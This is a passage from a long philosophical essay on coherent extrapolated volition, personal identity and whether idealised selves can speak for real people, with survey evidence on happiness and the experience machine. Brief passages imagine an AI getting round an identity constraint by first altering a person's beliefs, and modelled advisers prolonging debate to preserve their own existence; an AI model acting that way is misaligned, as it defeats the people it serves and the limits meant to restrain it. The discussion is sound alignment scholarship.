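A transgender woman who commented on the essay objected that Yudkowsky was treating gendered behaviour as built into the brain, when much of it may have social origins. In her experience, gender identity worked like any other social identity. Her objection casts doubt on his example, but the problem about memory does not depend on that example. If the AI removed whatever makes music moving to Mara, she might remember every concert she had played and not know why she had cared. Memory would still link her to her past in one sense, but she would have lost much of what made that link valuable.

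Yudkowsky does not want to preserve human emotions for ever. He doubts that anyone wants to still be craving chocolate-chip cookies when the last star goes cold. But he warns that after the wrong change "you won't want to change back", and he asks for criteria that distinguish good emotional changes from bad ones. The identity constraint does not provide them, because Mara could become cruel while remaining the same person, or become kinder but no longer be the same person.

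In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala describes a further danger of small changes. On a bad day, someone adjusts her brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss, which used to repel her, now seems less objectionable, so she adjusts a little more. She chooses each small step willingly, but the person who chooses the last step has very different standards from the person who chose the first. Sotala fears that she could end up with nothing recognisably human about her. This process would meet Bostrom's demands for gradual and voluntary change, but she would lose many of her original desires.

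The obvious safeguard is to ask the original Mara about the whole sequence before it starts. If she would reject where it leads, her later agreement to each step should count for less. But this lets her veto her own later development, much as the young Russian tried to bind his older self, and at twenty she may be wrong about what is worth keeping.

The first reader to comment on *Changing Emotions* rejected the search for a boundary. He argued that whether someone tomorrow is the same person as you is not an objective fact, and that we could even modify ourselves to believe that sleep ends a person's existence. He thought we should deliberately shape our intuitions where they are weak. His advice to anyone who wants to try a different kind of life was "Just decide that it's still you."

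For Mara, this would make the dilemma easy to escape. She could have the alteration, decide that the mathematician is her, and enjoy the proofs. But if identity depends on a decision, we need to know whose decision counts. The mathematician will probably say that she is Mara, and the present Mara may deny it. An AI could also make them agree by changing the present Mara's beliefs about identity first, in which case the constraint would no longer restrict the AI at all. (Psychologists have studied which changes people think someone can survive, and a later section covers their results.)

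### Where the constraint comes from

The 2004 CEV text has no explicit rule that people must remain themselves, though it has some hints of one. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence. Fred would need years of education before he could specify the code for an AI that would act well, and different possible Freds would write different code. Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would recognise any of these Freds. But the procedure would consult these idealised selves without having to turn the real Fred into one of them. The next section takes up the separate question of whether an idealised self is still the same person.

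Yudkowsky gives a clearer hint when he advises humanity to "Take it sloooow" after superintelligence arrives, and says he has become much more careful with his "Humanity points". But this advice is about pace, and Sotala's example shows that slow change can still go a very long way. The idea of distance can't substitute for an identity rule either, because distance measures how hard an extrapolated wish would be to explain to Mara, and she might readily understand a proposal to replace her.

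Yudkowsky includes people's wishes to live and to be free among those the procedure takes into account. So if most people want to remain themselves, and still would after reflection, CEV would provide a reason to protect them. But he does not guarantee this protection. His list of things about the future that might horrify us includes the possibility that everyone is uploaded, meaning that a computer would run their minds, "whether they like it or not".

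We could justify an identity constraint in at least three ways, and each would give it a different scope.

The requirement might follow from what it means for something to be good for Mara. Railton defines her good by what her idealised self would want her to want, and a life that somebody else lives does not seem to benefit her. This makes the requirement hard to reject, but also rather weak. It implies that the AI cannot justify replacing Mara by saying that the new life would be good *for her*, but leaves open whether replacing her would be wrong and whether she could want it for some other reason, as Overvold's father wanted his sons to be educated more than he wanted to live.

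The constraint might instead depend on Mara's wish to survive. Nozick's transformation machine has a similar condition, since it makes us into whoever we would like to be only so far as we remain ourselves. But Mara might give up this wish on reflection, because she would rather have a wiser successor than go on as she is. If Parfit is right, her idealised self would also know that identity does not matter in the way she had supposed, and this knowledge might weaken her wish to survive and the protection it was supposed to give her.

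Finally, the requirement might be a moral rule against replacing people without their consent, which would hold even if the successor were happier and everyone else approved. This would give Mara the firmest protection. But Yudkowsky refuses to build rights into the starting procedure. He expects that if he listed ten, at least three would be wrong, though he guesses that whatever replaces the procedure will have a bill of rights. A programmer who added an identity rule would have to choose between the intuitive view and Parfit's, and between limiting the speed of change and limiting its total amount. A mistake in either choice might be hard to correct later.

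### People born later

All of these versions give little protection to people who do not exist yet, because the constraint requires a later person to be the same as an earlier one, and the unborn have no earlier self to preserve. An AI that could not alter Mara could still arrange for everyone born from now on to love proofs and find music dull. Nobody would lose their identity, and once the present generation had died, everyone would enjoy the contemplative world that had bored Mara.

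CEV would not take these people's wishes into account either, since it starts from the wishes of people now alive. Yudkowsky thinks at least some of the key decisions rightly belong to the present generation, which will be "creating and becoming the minds who rethink". So Mara's generation could decide what later people will enjoy.

People designed to love a narrow life would be hard to describe as victims, because different people might have existed in their place if the designers had chosen different tastes. Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*, in which an act can seem wrong because of its effect on future people even though it makes no particular person worse off. Someone who objects to designing people this way would have to argue that such lives lack something valuable, or that nobody should have so much control over another person's tastes, and the identity constraint supports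 neither argument.

Babies are a difficult intermediate case because they already exist but have few memories or intentions that could link them to the adults they will become. Yudkowsky worries that if an AI extrapolated only from an infant's mind, the infant might never become a recognisable human adult, because we expect it to become one on the basis of its genes and parents, not its mind at six months. He would rather let the majority's wishes correct this. But a majority with that power could also steer the baby towards a love of proofs. By Parfit's measure, the baby would be about as closely connected to the resulting mathematician as to the musician it might otherwise have become.

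## Whether an idealised self can speak for the actual one

Identity also matters when we idealise someone's preferences. An idealised Mara, who knows every relevant fact and never reasons badly, may differ from the actual Mara at least as much as a mathematician created overnight would. If the idealised Mara is in effect somebody else, her endorsement of a life the actual Mara would hate carries less weight.

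The judgement of Mara's idealised self could still carry some authority even if that self is a different person. A patient has good reason to take his doctor's advice because she knows more of the facts about his health than he does. If idealised Mara is like the doctor, all that matters is whether she is reliable. But Railton identifies Mara's good with what her idealised self would want her to want, and CEV treats that self's conclusions as Mara's own wishes. For either role, the idealised self has to be enough like Mara to speak for her.

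### Appreciating every possible life

People sometimes have to choose between a religious life and a secular one, or between the arts and business. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asks how we can compare the loves, hates, pleasures and pains of the different people we would become. She is criticising full-information theories of a person's good, such as Railton's.

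One argument, described in a review by Norlin (1995), is that a person may not care what her idealised self wants. For example, the idealised self of someone who freely points out her friends' faults would need empathy to grasp how much this hurts them. If she has none herself, she may be unmoved by what that self wants, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie merely because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want her to. Norlin replies that whether ordinary people would care is an empirical question.

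Rosati's other argument is that no single person could do the judging at all:

- To compare two lives properly, the adviser must fully appreciate both, emotionally as well as intellectually.
- Some lives can be fully appreciated only by a certain sort of person. A life of sympathetic attention to others takes one sort, and a life of resolute obtuseness takes another.
- Someone able to appreciate both would have to change character so completely between them that she had no independent personality left.
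- Without one, she could not prefer either life.

Choosing between two flavours of ice cream is different, because eating one does not turn you into someone with different tastes.

Mara's choice seems to fall in between. Many people love both music and mathematics, so one mind could probably appreciate both lives. Rosati's argument has more force against the ten thousand years of wordless contemplation, which might suit only someone who cared nothing for music. Norlin thinks that even in hard cases Rosati shows only that an ideal adviser is very difficult to imagine, not that one is impossible.

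He also suggests avoiding the criticism by asking what Mara would want if she knew everything *she* was capable of knowing. Murphy (1999) similarly thinks that a theory with a more modest requirement might escape it. Mara would still be recognisably herself under such a theory, but she might misjudge lives she could not imagine. Yudkowsky's phrase "knew more" is compatible with this modest requirement, but Arbital's restatement is not, because it has people know everything the AI knows.

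Rosati also objects that these theories identify a person with her current motives, so they cannot properly address the question of what kind of person to be. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. This reply suits CEV, which explicitly takes into account who people wish to become. A version of Mara who loves proofs has some claim to represent her if she wishes she were someone who could love them, but much less if she has never wished for anything like that.

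### Sobel's four objections

The philosopher David Sobel had attacked the same theories a year earlier, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). His first objection is that there are *too many voices*. Mara's outlook changes during her life, so extrapolating from Mara at twenty and from Mara at sixty might produce advisers who disagree. Choosing one of them seems arbitrary, and combining them requires a rule for trading one adviser's wishes against another's.

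The next two objections rest on the claims that we can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can spoil our experience of another. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) recalls his example of first kisses. After many kisses, an adviser can no longer find out what a given kiss would be like for someone who had never kissed anybody. The adviser could avoid this by forgetting each life before starting the next, then recovering all the memories at the end. Sobel's second objection is that the adviser might still misjudge a life, because suddenly remembering it among thousands of others is very unlike living it.

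His third is that the process might drive the adviser insane. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps anyone who stayed sane would be too different from Mara to speak for her.

Sobel's last objection is that the adviser might conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead. If an accident were going to leave you with only a fraction of your present mental abilities, you might now think that life not worth living, even though the injured person could be cheerful and glad to be alive. An idealised self who had enjoyed far richer experiences might see Mara's life the same way. She would see little difference between the music and the mathematics, because both would seem pitiful to her.

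Sobel can accept that death is sometimes best for a person. He objects that the adviser would reach this verdict by comparing Mara's life with the adviser's own, instead of judging how good Mara's life is in itself. The objection therefore casts doubt on milder recommendations too. If the adviser undervalues everything within Mara's reach, she may undervalue Mara's enjoyment of music and recommend dull mathematics because understanding is the only part of a human life that still impresses her.

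Murphy quotes Sobel's more general worry that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". People care about finishing a symphony partly because it is hard and their time is limited. A mind that could compose any symphony instantly might stop caring, and we could not easily tell whether it had discovered that symphonies were unimportant or had lost the ability to appreciate them.

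### Experiences that change the judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a related problem about ordinary decisions in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Suppose you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they say that they love it but that you cannot understand what it is like until you try. Paul argues that some experiences teach us things we could not have learned in any other way and also change what we want. Having a first child may be one of them. We cannot choose by imagining the outcome, and we cannot simply trust people who have had the experience, because it changed the preferences they use to judge it.

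If an AI can predict Mara's reactions accurately, it can tell her that after ten years of mathematics she would be glad she had switched. But prediction alone cannot settle whether to judge the switch by her present preferences or by the ones she would have then. Paul suggests that we can sometimes choose such an experience because we want to discover what we would become. Mara might reasonably switch for that reason, but someone content with who they are could reasonably decline.

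Yudkowsky gives his own example of why we should not always side with the later self. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think it was absolutely great, but he does not want his extrapolated volition to treat that predictable enthusiasm as a reason to give him heroin. He would rather it judged future experiences by his current values, including any value he now places on acquiring and satisfying new desires. By that standard, the fact that Mara could come to love proofs counts in favour of mathematics only to the extent that she now cares about coming to love new things.

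### A parliament of possible Maras

Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson defend *personal CEV*, the extrapolation of one individual's wishes, against Sobel. They argue partly that CEV, unlike Railton's definition, can survive an occasional error. In *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern similarly argues that if a moral theory failed whenever it left someone unable to work out the answer, every theory would fail. For example, a utilitarian might find a bomb that will destroy a planet if a certain computer program ever stops, and have no way of telling whether the program will stop.

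This reply succeeds against the demand for a perfect adviser. CEV has not failed if Mara's idealised self slightly misjudges one of ten thousand first kisses. The reply is less effective if the adviser is systematically biased, for example because she despises ordinary lives, since her errors would then all be in the same direction.

Muehlhauser and Williamson also propose a procedure, inspired by an idea of Bostrom's, in which the AI extrapolates many versions of Mara, starting from different times in her life and following different paths of development. Some of these versions form a parliament, which votes on what to recommend. Its members can also trade, giving way on matters they care little about in return for support on others.

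The parliament addresses the problem of too many voices by letting them negotiate, but the result depends on the rules. Suppose 40 of its 100 members favour mathematics, 35 music and 25 gardening, and the gardeners prefer music to mathematics. If each member votes once for her favourite, mathematics wins, but music beats mathematics by 60 to 40 in a direct contest. The members might instead agree on a life with some of each, which no single version would have chosen. Somebody also has to decide how many members to extrapolate from Mara at six and how many from Mara at sixty.

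Since each member follows only one path, nobody needs amnesia, and Sobel's second and third objections no longer apply in their original form. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that part of the problem remains. If we can judge some lives only by living them, no member can compare her own life with all the others. Madness could also be a problem again, because if most possible lives would drive Mara insane, choosing members at random could put insane members in charge. And if the models are detailed enough to be conscious, the designers may have created people they have obligations to.

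Readers also doubted whether the members would act for Mara. The members might prolong the debate to prolong their own existence, or each might argue for the life that would make Mara most like that member. They might even decide that Mara was not one of them and choose whatever life was most amusing to watch. These worries assume that the members have interests of their own, which an abstract model need not have. But they show why calling every member "Mara" does not guarantee loyalty to her, especially if some members have few of the direct links to her that Parfit calls connectedness.

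So the parliament seems a reasonable way to handle disagreement among versions of Mara who could each plausibly speak for her, but we need some other way to identify those versions. If no version of her could speak for her, a fair vote among them would give Mara no more reason to accept the result than a fair vote among strangers would.

### The adviser who looks down on Mara

Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that Sobel's last objection probably still applies to the parliament, because its members might also look down on ordinary lives. In a comment on their discussion, Yudkowsky suggested that the objection stems from how people evaluate gains and losses. According to *prospect theory*, a psychological account of how people make choices, we judge outcomes against our current situation, and losses typically hurt about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please us.

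Suppose we could score lives on a scale where zero is no better than being dead. The idealised self's life scores 1,000, Mara's scores 50, and some improvement would raise Mara's to 60. If the idealised self imagines moving from her life to Mara's improved one, she sees a loss of 940, which feels like 1,880 if losses count double. Mara would experience the same improved life as a gain of 10.

Yudkowsky argues that an extrapolation would have to remove this effect anyway. Experimenters can exploit it to make people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A procedure that needs consistent preferences must therefore first convert judgements about gains and losses into judgements about outcomes. The resulting self would see that 60 is better than 50 and that both are better than zero. If it also had an accurate model of Mara, it would know that the improvement would bring her joy.

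This answer works if the contempt comes only from the contrast between the two lives. But the idealised self might have changed her mind about the scale. Perhaps she now thinks that no life rises above zero without some experience unknown to humans. Correcting for loss aversion would not show whether she was right about that or had stopped valuing what Mara values. Some attachment to what we already have may also be a value rather than a mistake, in which case the conversion would discard part of what Mara cares about.

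Another reader replied that the obvious advice would be to raise Mara to the idealised self's level, since the AI must know how to do this to have produced the idealised self. But the AI might not know how if it has only predicted what such a mind would conclude. The advice also brings back the identity constraint, because Mara might not survive the improvement.

Gwern dismisses the contempt and the insanity as anthropomorphism, and an AI could use a model incapable of either. But the idealised self is supposed to speak for Mara because she is an improved Mara. As the designers remove human reactions to make her reliable, she becomes more like the doctor, whose authority depends on there being an independent fact about what is best for Mara. In CEV, Yudkowsky's rule about distance offers some protection against verdicts that Mara could never understand.

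### People who do not want to know

Some people would not want to know more. The forum post *Extrapolating an Obscurantist's Volition* considers an obscurantist who is proud of being ignorant and opposes the spread of certain knowledge, even to herself. If this ignorance is a core part of who she is, an extrapolation that starts by giving her that knowledge may preserve little of her.

Mara might be a mild case. Suppose her life as a musician depends on her never finding out how ordinary her playing is. Her idealised self knows this and recommends mathematics partly for that reason. Mara could object that she never wanted anyone who knew that to choose for her.

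The post distinguishes not wanting to know something from wanting to act as if one did not know it. Someone with only the first wish may have little to fear, because the AI can add the knowledge to its model of her without telling her. The second wish is harder to respect. A commenter imagines a woman with cancer who has a 10% chance of survival with conventional treatment and a 0.1% chance with homeopathy. She believes nobody can know whether homeopathy works, so she puts its chance of success at 50%. Conventional treatment would better serve her wish to survive. But her wish to decide as if the chance were 50% might be strong enough to persist after extrapolation, since people have often died for their beliefs.

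Another commenter replied that CEV could not work against the obscurantist's wishes, because its definition includes the phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" and refers to what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. The commenter concluded that someone who does not want her desires to change in any way has no personal CEV. The post's author answered that CEV would then fail to do its job for her, and that parts of the definition might contradict each other when applied to her, since "knew more" requires knowledge that the other clauses forbid.

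The commenter is right about the wording, but the conclusion seems too sweeping. Mara could refuse to have the truth about her playing used against her and still want the AI to know which foods would poison her. The procedure could extrapolate her wishes on every subject except her playing. But this would leave some real mistakes uncorrected, possibly including the cancer patient's.

Shemmer draws a different limit from the relation between the two selves. He argues that a fully informed self could not reasonably want me to have a desire that would be irrational for me, so its recommendations depend on what it could reliably convey to me. If nothing could bring Mara to see the point of mathematics, her idealised self should not want her to want it, even if that self can see the point.

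### Why idealise at all

We have assumed that Mara's wishes need improving. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asks what justifies this. You have good reason to charge your watch's battery because there is a correct time for the watch to match. But if the time simply *were* whatever your watch showed, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong. Similarly, we have reason to improve Mara's judgement if there is a fact about what is good for her that is independent of her wants. If her wants are what make things good for her, it is unclear why we should correct them first.

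Enoch thinks this leaves such theories with two bad options. They can rely on actual wants, which often lead people to things that do them no good, or on idealised wants because those give more plausible answers, which looks ad hoc. He exempts theories that openly aim to revise our ordinary idea of value, and Sobel notes that many defenders of idealisation, including Railton, present their views that way.

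Sobel also offers a direct answer. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we might clean her palate between samples and vary their order, so that toothpaste does not spoil the first one. These steps give her an accurate impression of each flavour without assuming that we already know which one she ought to prefer. In the same way, idealisation should give people an accurate forecast of what their options would be like. A desire that depends on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing as it really is.

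This is a good reason to tell Mara that she will find the proofs dull, or that she would love some instrument she has never tried, but it is not obviously a reason to change her motives. Knowing what a life is like is different from having more self-control, less hatred or a greater love of abstraction, so the reason supports "knew more" much better than "were more the people we wished we were". The second phrase needs some other support, such as Mara's own wish to become that sort of person. Sobel's defence also needs the accurate forecast to be possible. He questioned this in an earlier article, and he acknowledges that those objections still need an answer.

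### Conflicting idealisations and present choice

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had been inclined to think that idealised attitudes determine what is valuable for a person. To illustrate where full information might lead, he imagines Galaxy Joe, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world contains patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. Galaxy Joe says the patterns are a bit like happiness, but when Carlsmith asks whether they are conscious, the closest short answer is no. Galaxy Joe warns him that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake.

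Carlsmith's idealised self, Galaxy Joe, endorses a world where perhaps nobody enjoys anything, which is an extreme version of our original question. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same idealisation, but he still wonders whether Galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has turned into an alien.

Carlsmith finds the same difficulty in smaller changes. Suppose a novel with no falsehoods in it would turn you from an altruist into an egoist, or time in a bliss machine would convince you that such bliss was the highest good. You might call either change brainwashing beforehand, even though you would say afterwards that you had learned something. We need a way to decide which processes count as improvements, and Carlsmith considers three possible ways.

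We could choose an idealisation process without consulting the person's attitudes, for example by giving her all the facts. But the order in which she learned them might affect what she ended up valuing, and she may still not know how to resolve a conflict between two things she values for their own sake. We could use the process she actually favours, but she may be torn about that too, and it is unclear why her wishes about her own desires should always overrule those desires. Or we could use the process she would favour after idealisation, but we would first have to choose an idealisation, and a brainwashed person might approve of the brainwashing. If we asked ten copies of Mara to think for a thousand years, we would still need a reason for choosing ten copies rather than a hundred.

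Different idealisation processes might lead to the same result, which would make the choice between them less important. Even if they did not, their results might overlap a good deal. Carlsmith doubts that many versions of him would devote themselves to eating bricks, so it would still be a mistake for him to do so. Similarly, if nearly all of Mara's idealised selves rejected some life, that would be good evidence against choosing it for her. But if they were divided between music and mathematics, their preferences would not help her choose between the two.

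Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are candidate advisers and that we have to decide how far to trust each one. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend can reject that self, along with the parts of himself that would lead to it. Our present choices partly create who we are, and we have to make them ourselves, whatever we would choose in other conditions.

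On this view, Mara has not made an error just because her idealised self would choose mathematics. She could be making an ordinary mistake about what that life involves, but once she understands it, she may refuse it. How much she should defer also depends on how settled her values are. Lukas observed in reply to Carlsmith that someone unsure of her values has much to gain from reflection, while someone with firm convictions could lose something she thinks worth fighting for.

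However, present choice cannot do all the work. Mara at twenty and Mara at forty may choose differently, and an AI that affects everyone's future cannot wait for each person to finish deciding who to be. (A later section considers rules that would give the actual self a veto.)

### When actual and extrapolated wishes conflict

Participants in another forum debate disagreed about whose wishes an AI should follow in the meantime. One objected that CEV would promote extrapolated values over the conflicting values people actually have. His opponent replied with a variant of Yudkowsky's boxes, in which someone wants the blue box because she thinks it holds a diamond, but opening it would kill her. The critic answered that a powerful AI could put a diamond in a third box, paint it blue and give her that. His opponent pointed out that her extrapolated wishes would recommend exactly this, since she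 never wanted the box for its own sake.

The critic conceded the point about boxes, but the dispute continued. The woman already wants the diamond and wants to live, so we can describe the case entirely in terms of her actual wishes. The real conflict arises when the AI predicts that people will come to value something they do not value now. The critic thought that present values should guide any such change, because the AI could be wrong about future values and its actions would influence which values people came to hold. His opponent replied that people's actual values are certain to conflict, whereas extrapolation might find a consistent set that everyone would share. The critic thought finding such a set was almost certainly impossible.

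Another participant described a thirty-year space voyage for which either the traveller chooses all the food now, with no time to research nutrition, or an expert chooses it after analysing the traveller's body. The critic preferred the expert but denied that the same reasoning supported CEV. He said that what keeps a body healthy is a fairly objective question, unlike many questions about how to live. He wanted an AI that offered expert advice and let people decide for themselves wherever they could recover from a mistake. The other participant answered that we should use whichever process is more reliable, and that we have no reason to assume that process takes place in our own heads.

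"Reliable" means likely to get the right answer, so the reply is persuasive only where there is a right answer independent of what Mara chooses. There is such an answer about whether she will still be bored after three years of mathematics, and the AI's forecast should outweigh her guess, but there may be none about whether understanding is worth the boredom. If she can try mathematics for a year and then return to her music, letting her decide does little harm even if her idealised self is right. The critic's rule gives much less guidance about an irreversible change to her mind, because if she chose wrongly, the person who had to live with the mistake might no longer be able to recognise it.

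## What experiments and surveys show about enjoyment, choice and identity

Mara, Heathwood's Samaritan and Galaxy Joe are invented, but real people also have to choose between enjoyment and other things they care about. Economists and psychologists have asked thousands of them what they would do, and other researchers have asked which changes a person could go through and still be the same person. Nobody in these studies had an idealised self's knowledge or powers of reasoning, so their answers show where an extrapolation would start but are only weak evidence of where it would end.

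### Choosing the option that seems less happy

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues gave pairs of options to 2,699 people in the United States. They asked most of them both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. The respondents were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell University. One scenario compares a job that pays $80,000 a year and allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night with one that pays $140,000 but has unusual hours that allow only about six.

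On average, people chose the option they expected to make them happier 83% of the time. The exceptions often went mainly in one direction.

| Choice between A and B | Respondents | Expected A to be happier, chose B | Expected B to be happier, chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep (A) or more income (B) | National sample | 7% | 1% |
| More sleep (A) or more income (B) | Cornell students | 23% | 1% |
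| Following a passion (A) or a practical career (B) | Cornell students | 35% | 3% |
| A fun, social college (A) or a highly selective one (B) | Cornell students | 22% | 3% |
| A concert (A) or a duty (B) | Denver patients | 7% | 12% |
| An apple (A) or an orange (B) | Cornell students | 3% | 2% |

The Cornell figures leave out students who expected to be equally happy either way. The fruit question was a check on the method, because Benjamin and colleagues could think of no reason to choose a fruit except enjoyment. The two answers almost always matched.

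The choice between a passion and a practical career is the closest to Mara's. More than a third of the students thought that following their passion would make them happier but still chose the practical career. They didn't necessarily do so out of high ideals. After the student's own happiness, the best predictors of choice in that scenario were the family's happiness, a sense of purpose and social status. A wish for purpose might well survive reflection, while a wish to impress people seems more likely to fade. Among the people surveyed in the waiting room, more chose the concert while expecting the duty to make them happier than chose the duty while expecting the concert to, so people who choose against their expected happiness don't always choose the nobler option.

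Across all ten student scenarios, expected happiness accounted for 38% of the variation in choices. Eleven other aspects of life, including health, romance and control over one's life, together accounted for 21% without happiness, and adding them to happiness raised the total only to 41%. Happiness was by far the best single predictor, but the other aspects added 13 percentage points in the career scenario, a kind of decision the students had named among the most important in their lives.

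Careless answers do not seem to explain most of the mismatches. When Benjamin and colleagues asked the students about any mismatches between their answers, only 7% called them mistakes, though 23% thought they would regret them. They also asked many respondents which option they would *want themselves* to choose, which resembles CEV's clause about being more the people we wished we were. That answer differed from the predicted choice in 28% of cases, so weakness of will may be common. But using that answer in place of the predicted choice did not change the main result that factors other than happiness help explain what people choose.

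UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* says this research found that even very informed, very intelligent people do not always put happiness first. The Cornell students may be intelligent, but they had no extra information about the jobs and no chance to try them. The surveys show only that ordinary people sometimes knowingly choose what they expect to enjoy less, not how many would still do so after a year of thought.

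One pilot question asked students to compare a world in which women have today's political and economic freedoms with a world in which they do not. Significantly more students chose the freer world while expecting to be happier in the less free one than did the reverse. Reflection would probably strengthen the preference for the freer world. Some people seem to want control over their lives even when they think it will make them less happy, as Yudkowsky says he does.

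### Trading happiness for health, money or children

Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2015) point out in *Would You Choose to be Happy?* that the 83% figure may exaggerate how much people care about happiness. Someone might choose the well-paid job because she wants the money, and also believe that the money will make her happy. Her two answers would match even though happiness was not her reason.

To avoid this, they included the level of happiness in the description of each life. Their 2013 online survey covered 6,437 people in the UK and 6,555 in the US. In a typical question, people chose between a life in which they felt satisfied but did not have enough money to get by and one in which they had enough money but did not feel satisfied. Other versions replaced satisfaction with daily happiness or a sense that one's activities are worthwhile, and money with health, family, career or education.

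About 60% chose the life with more happiness, but the result depended heavily on what they had to give up. In the UK, 77% chose satisfaction over a successful career, and between 61% and 66% chose it over money, family or education, but only 31% chose it over good health. More detailed descriptions weakened the preference for health, though it persisted in the UK. In one pair, Michael is strong and healthy but grumpy and anxious, and would rate his happiness at 4 out of 10. Justin has a chronic disease and moderate pain several times a day, but he is cheerful and would rate his at 8. Given descriptions like these, between 37% and 49% of British respondents and between 46% and 56% of Americans preferred the happier life.

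Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would you choose to be happy?*, the published version of the study, conclude that people on average prefer every kind of happiness tested to everything except health. Perhaps respondents thought that an unhappy but healthy person could become happier, whereas Justin would always have his disease. They might also have disbelieved the descriptions, but Dolan writes in LSE Business Review's *Would you choose to be happy?* that only about 15% of people doubted that such lives were possible, and that people found the health scenarios no harder to believe than the others. Dolan is inclined to think that people ought to care only about what contributes to happiness. His co-authors disagree, and the survey could not have settled the matter because it measured only what people do prefer.

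For Mara, the comparison between kinds of happiness is more relevant. When the descriptions were short, British respondents were about 7 percentage points more likely to give up something else for daily happiness than for satisfaction, and about 4 points less likely to do so for a sense that life is worthwhile than for satisfaction. This suggests that more people would favour the music, which cheers Mara up, over worthy but dull mathematics. But the evidence is indirect, because respondents never chose directly between good moods and a sense of worth. When the descriptions were longer, they also slightly favoured worthwhileness over satisfaction.

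People also tended to prefer lives that resembled their own. The highest earners in the UK were about 10 percentage points less likely than the lowest earners to choose the happier life, and parents of three or more children were about 10 points less likely than people without children. *Better the devil you know* (Adler, Dolan and colleagues, 2021), a later study of 4,000 people, found that happier people were more likely to choose happy lives and healthier people to choose healthy ones. This may be because people value what they know, or because they ended up with what they already valued. If the first explanation is right, Mara the musician and Mara the mathematician might each sincerely prefer her own life, which is the problem Sobel raised about extrapolating from one person at different ages.

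These choices were all hypothetical, but Adler and colleagues also describe how Benjamin's team studied a real one. American medical graduates rank the hospital programmes where they want to train, and an algorithm uses the rankings to assign them to jobs, so they have good reason to answer honestly. Prestige, stress and career prospects had very different weights in these rankings than in the graduates' predictions of their own happiness. So the gap between choice and expected happiness also appears when the choice has real consequences.

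### Surveys about the experience machine

In Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, the alternative to reality offers far more pleasure than any job or college. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, presented it to first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 of 79 (84%) preferred reality.

Many of those who refused gave reasons that had little to do with the value of reality. About a third of them rejected some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would malfunction. Another 9% said that coming out every two years would be depressing, which is a good reason for a hedonist to refuse.

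The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were defending whatever life they already had. In 2010 he reversed the scenario, telling students that they had been living in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. In one version, the student's real life was in a maximum-security prison, and only 3 of 24 (13%) chose reality. Discussions of the study sometimes compare this figure with Weijers's 84% as though only the starting point had changed, but students could prefer the machine to prison without any irrational attachment to the familiar. A fairer comparison comes from a version in which De Brigard said only that life outside was nothing like the life the students knew, and 59% chose to stay in the machine. Basil Smith obtained 71% with a similar question and a more varied sample from two countries, though he put more emphasis on having to start life anew.

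Psychologists call an inappropriate preference for things to stay as they are *status quo bias*, but some reasons for staying are sensible. Smith suggested that people wanted to keep their existing relationships, and *Experience machine experiments* discusses this as a possibly rational explanation of De Brigard's results. A woman who stays in the machine for her friends, even simulated ones, may care more about them than about pleasure. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard again attributes much of people's reluctance to switch to psychological factors such as status quo bias and risk aversion, and points to people who find fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

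Weijers tried to design a fairer test by asking respondents what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed that half much more. In this version, 55% favoured the machine, and the preference for reality was about 40 percentage points lower than in Nozick's scenario. It fell by about 16 points when Weijers removed distracting features of the original, by another 12 when he asked about a stranger instead of the respondent, and by a final 12 when he divided the stranger's past equally between the machine and reality. Only the last step isolates familiarity, so familiarity bias, which gets most of the attention, may explain less of the result than the other flaws do.

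Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared the experience machine with a pill that provides the pleasure without replacing the world. In their survey, 29% accepted the machine and 53% accepted the pill. This gives Nozick some support, since it suggests that many people who refuse the machine object to losing contact with the world and would accept artificial pleasure. But a pill is also more familiar than a tank with electrodes, which may explain part of the difference.

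In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr tested whether philosophers are better than other people at ignoring irrelevant details, and found them only slightly more consistent. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers misimagined the scenario in some way, compared with 39% of everyone else.

Weijers concludes that his improved scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories that say only our mental states matter to our well-being. The claim that some people care about more than their experiences needs much less evidence. Even in his version, 45% of respondents recommended that the stranger choose reality, although it would mean considerably less pleasure. But none of these surveys included a question about whether people would accept decades of boredom for an ideal.

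### Wanting, liking and approving

People can also pursue things they do not enjoy for reasons that have nothing to do with ideals. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish two brain processes that usually work together: *liking*, the pleasure of having a reward, and *wanting*, the pull towards getting it. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), they argued that the brain chemical dopamine is responsible for wanting but not for liking.

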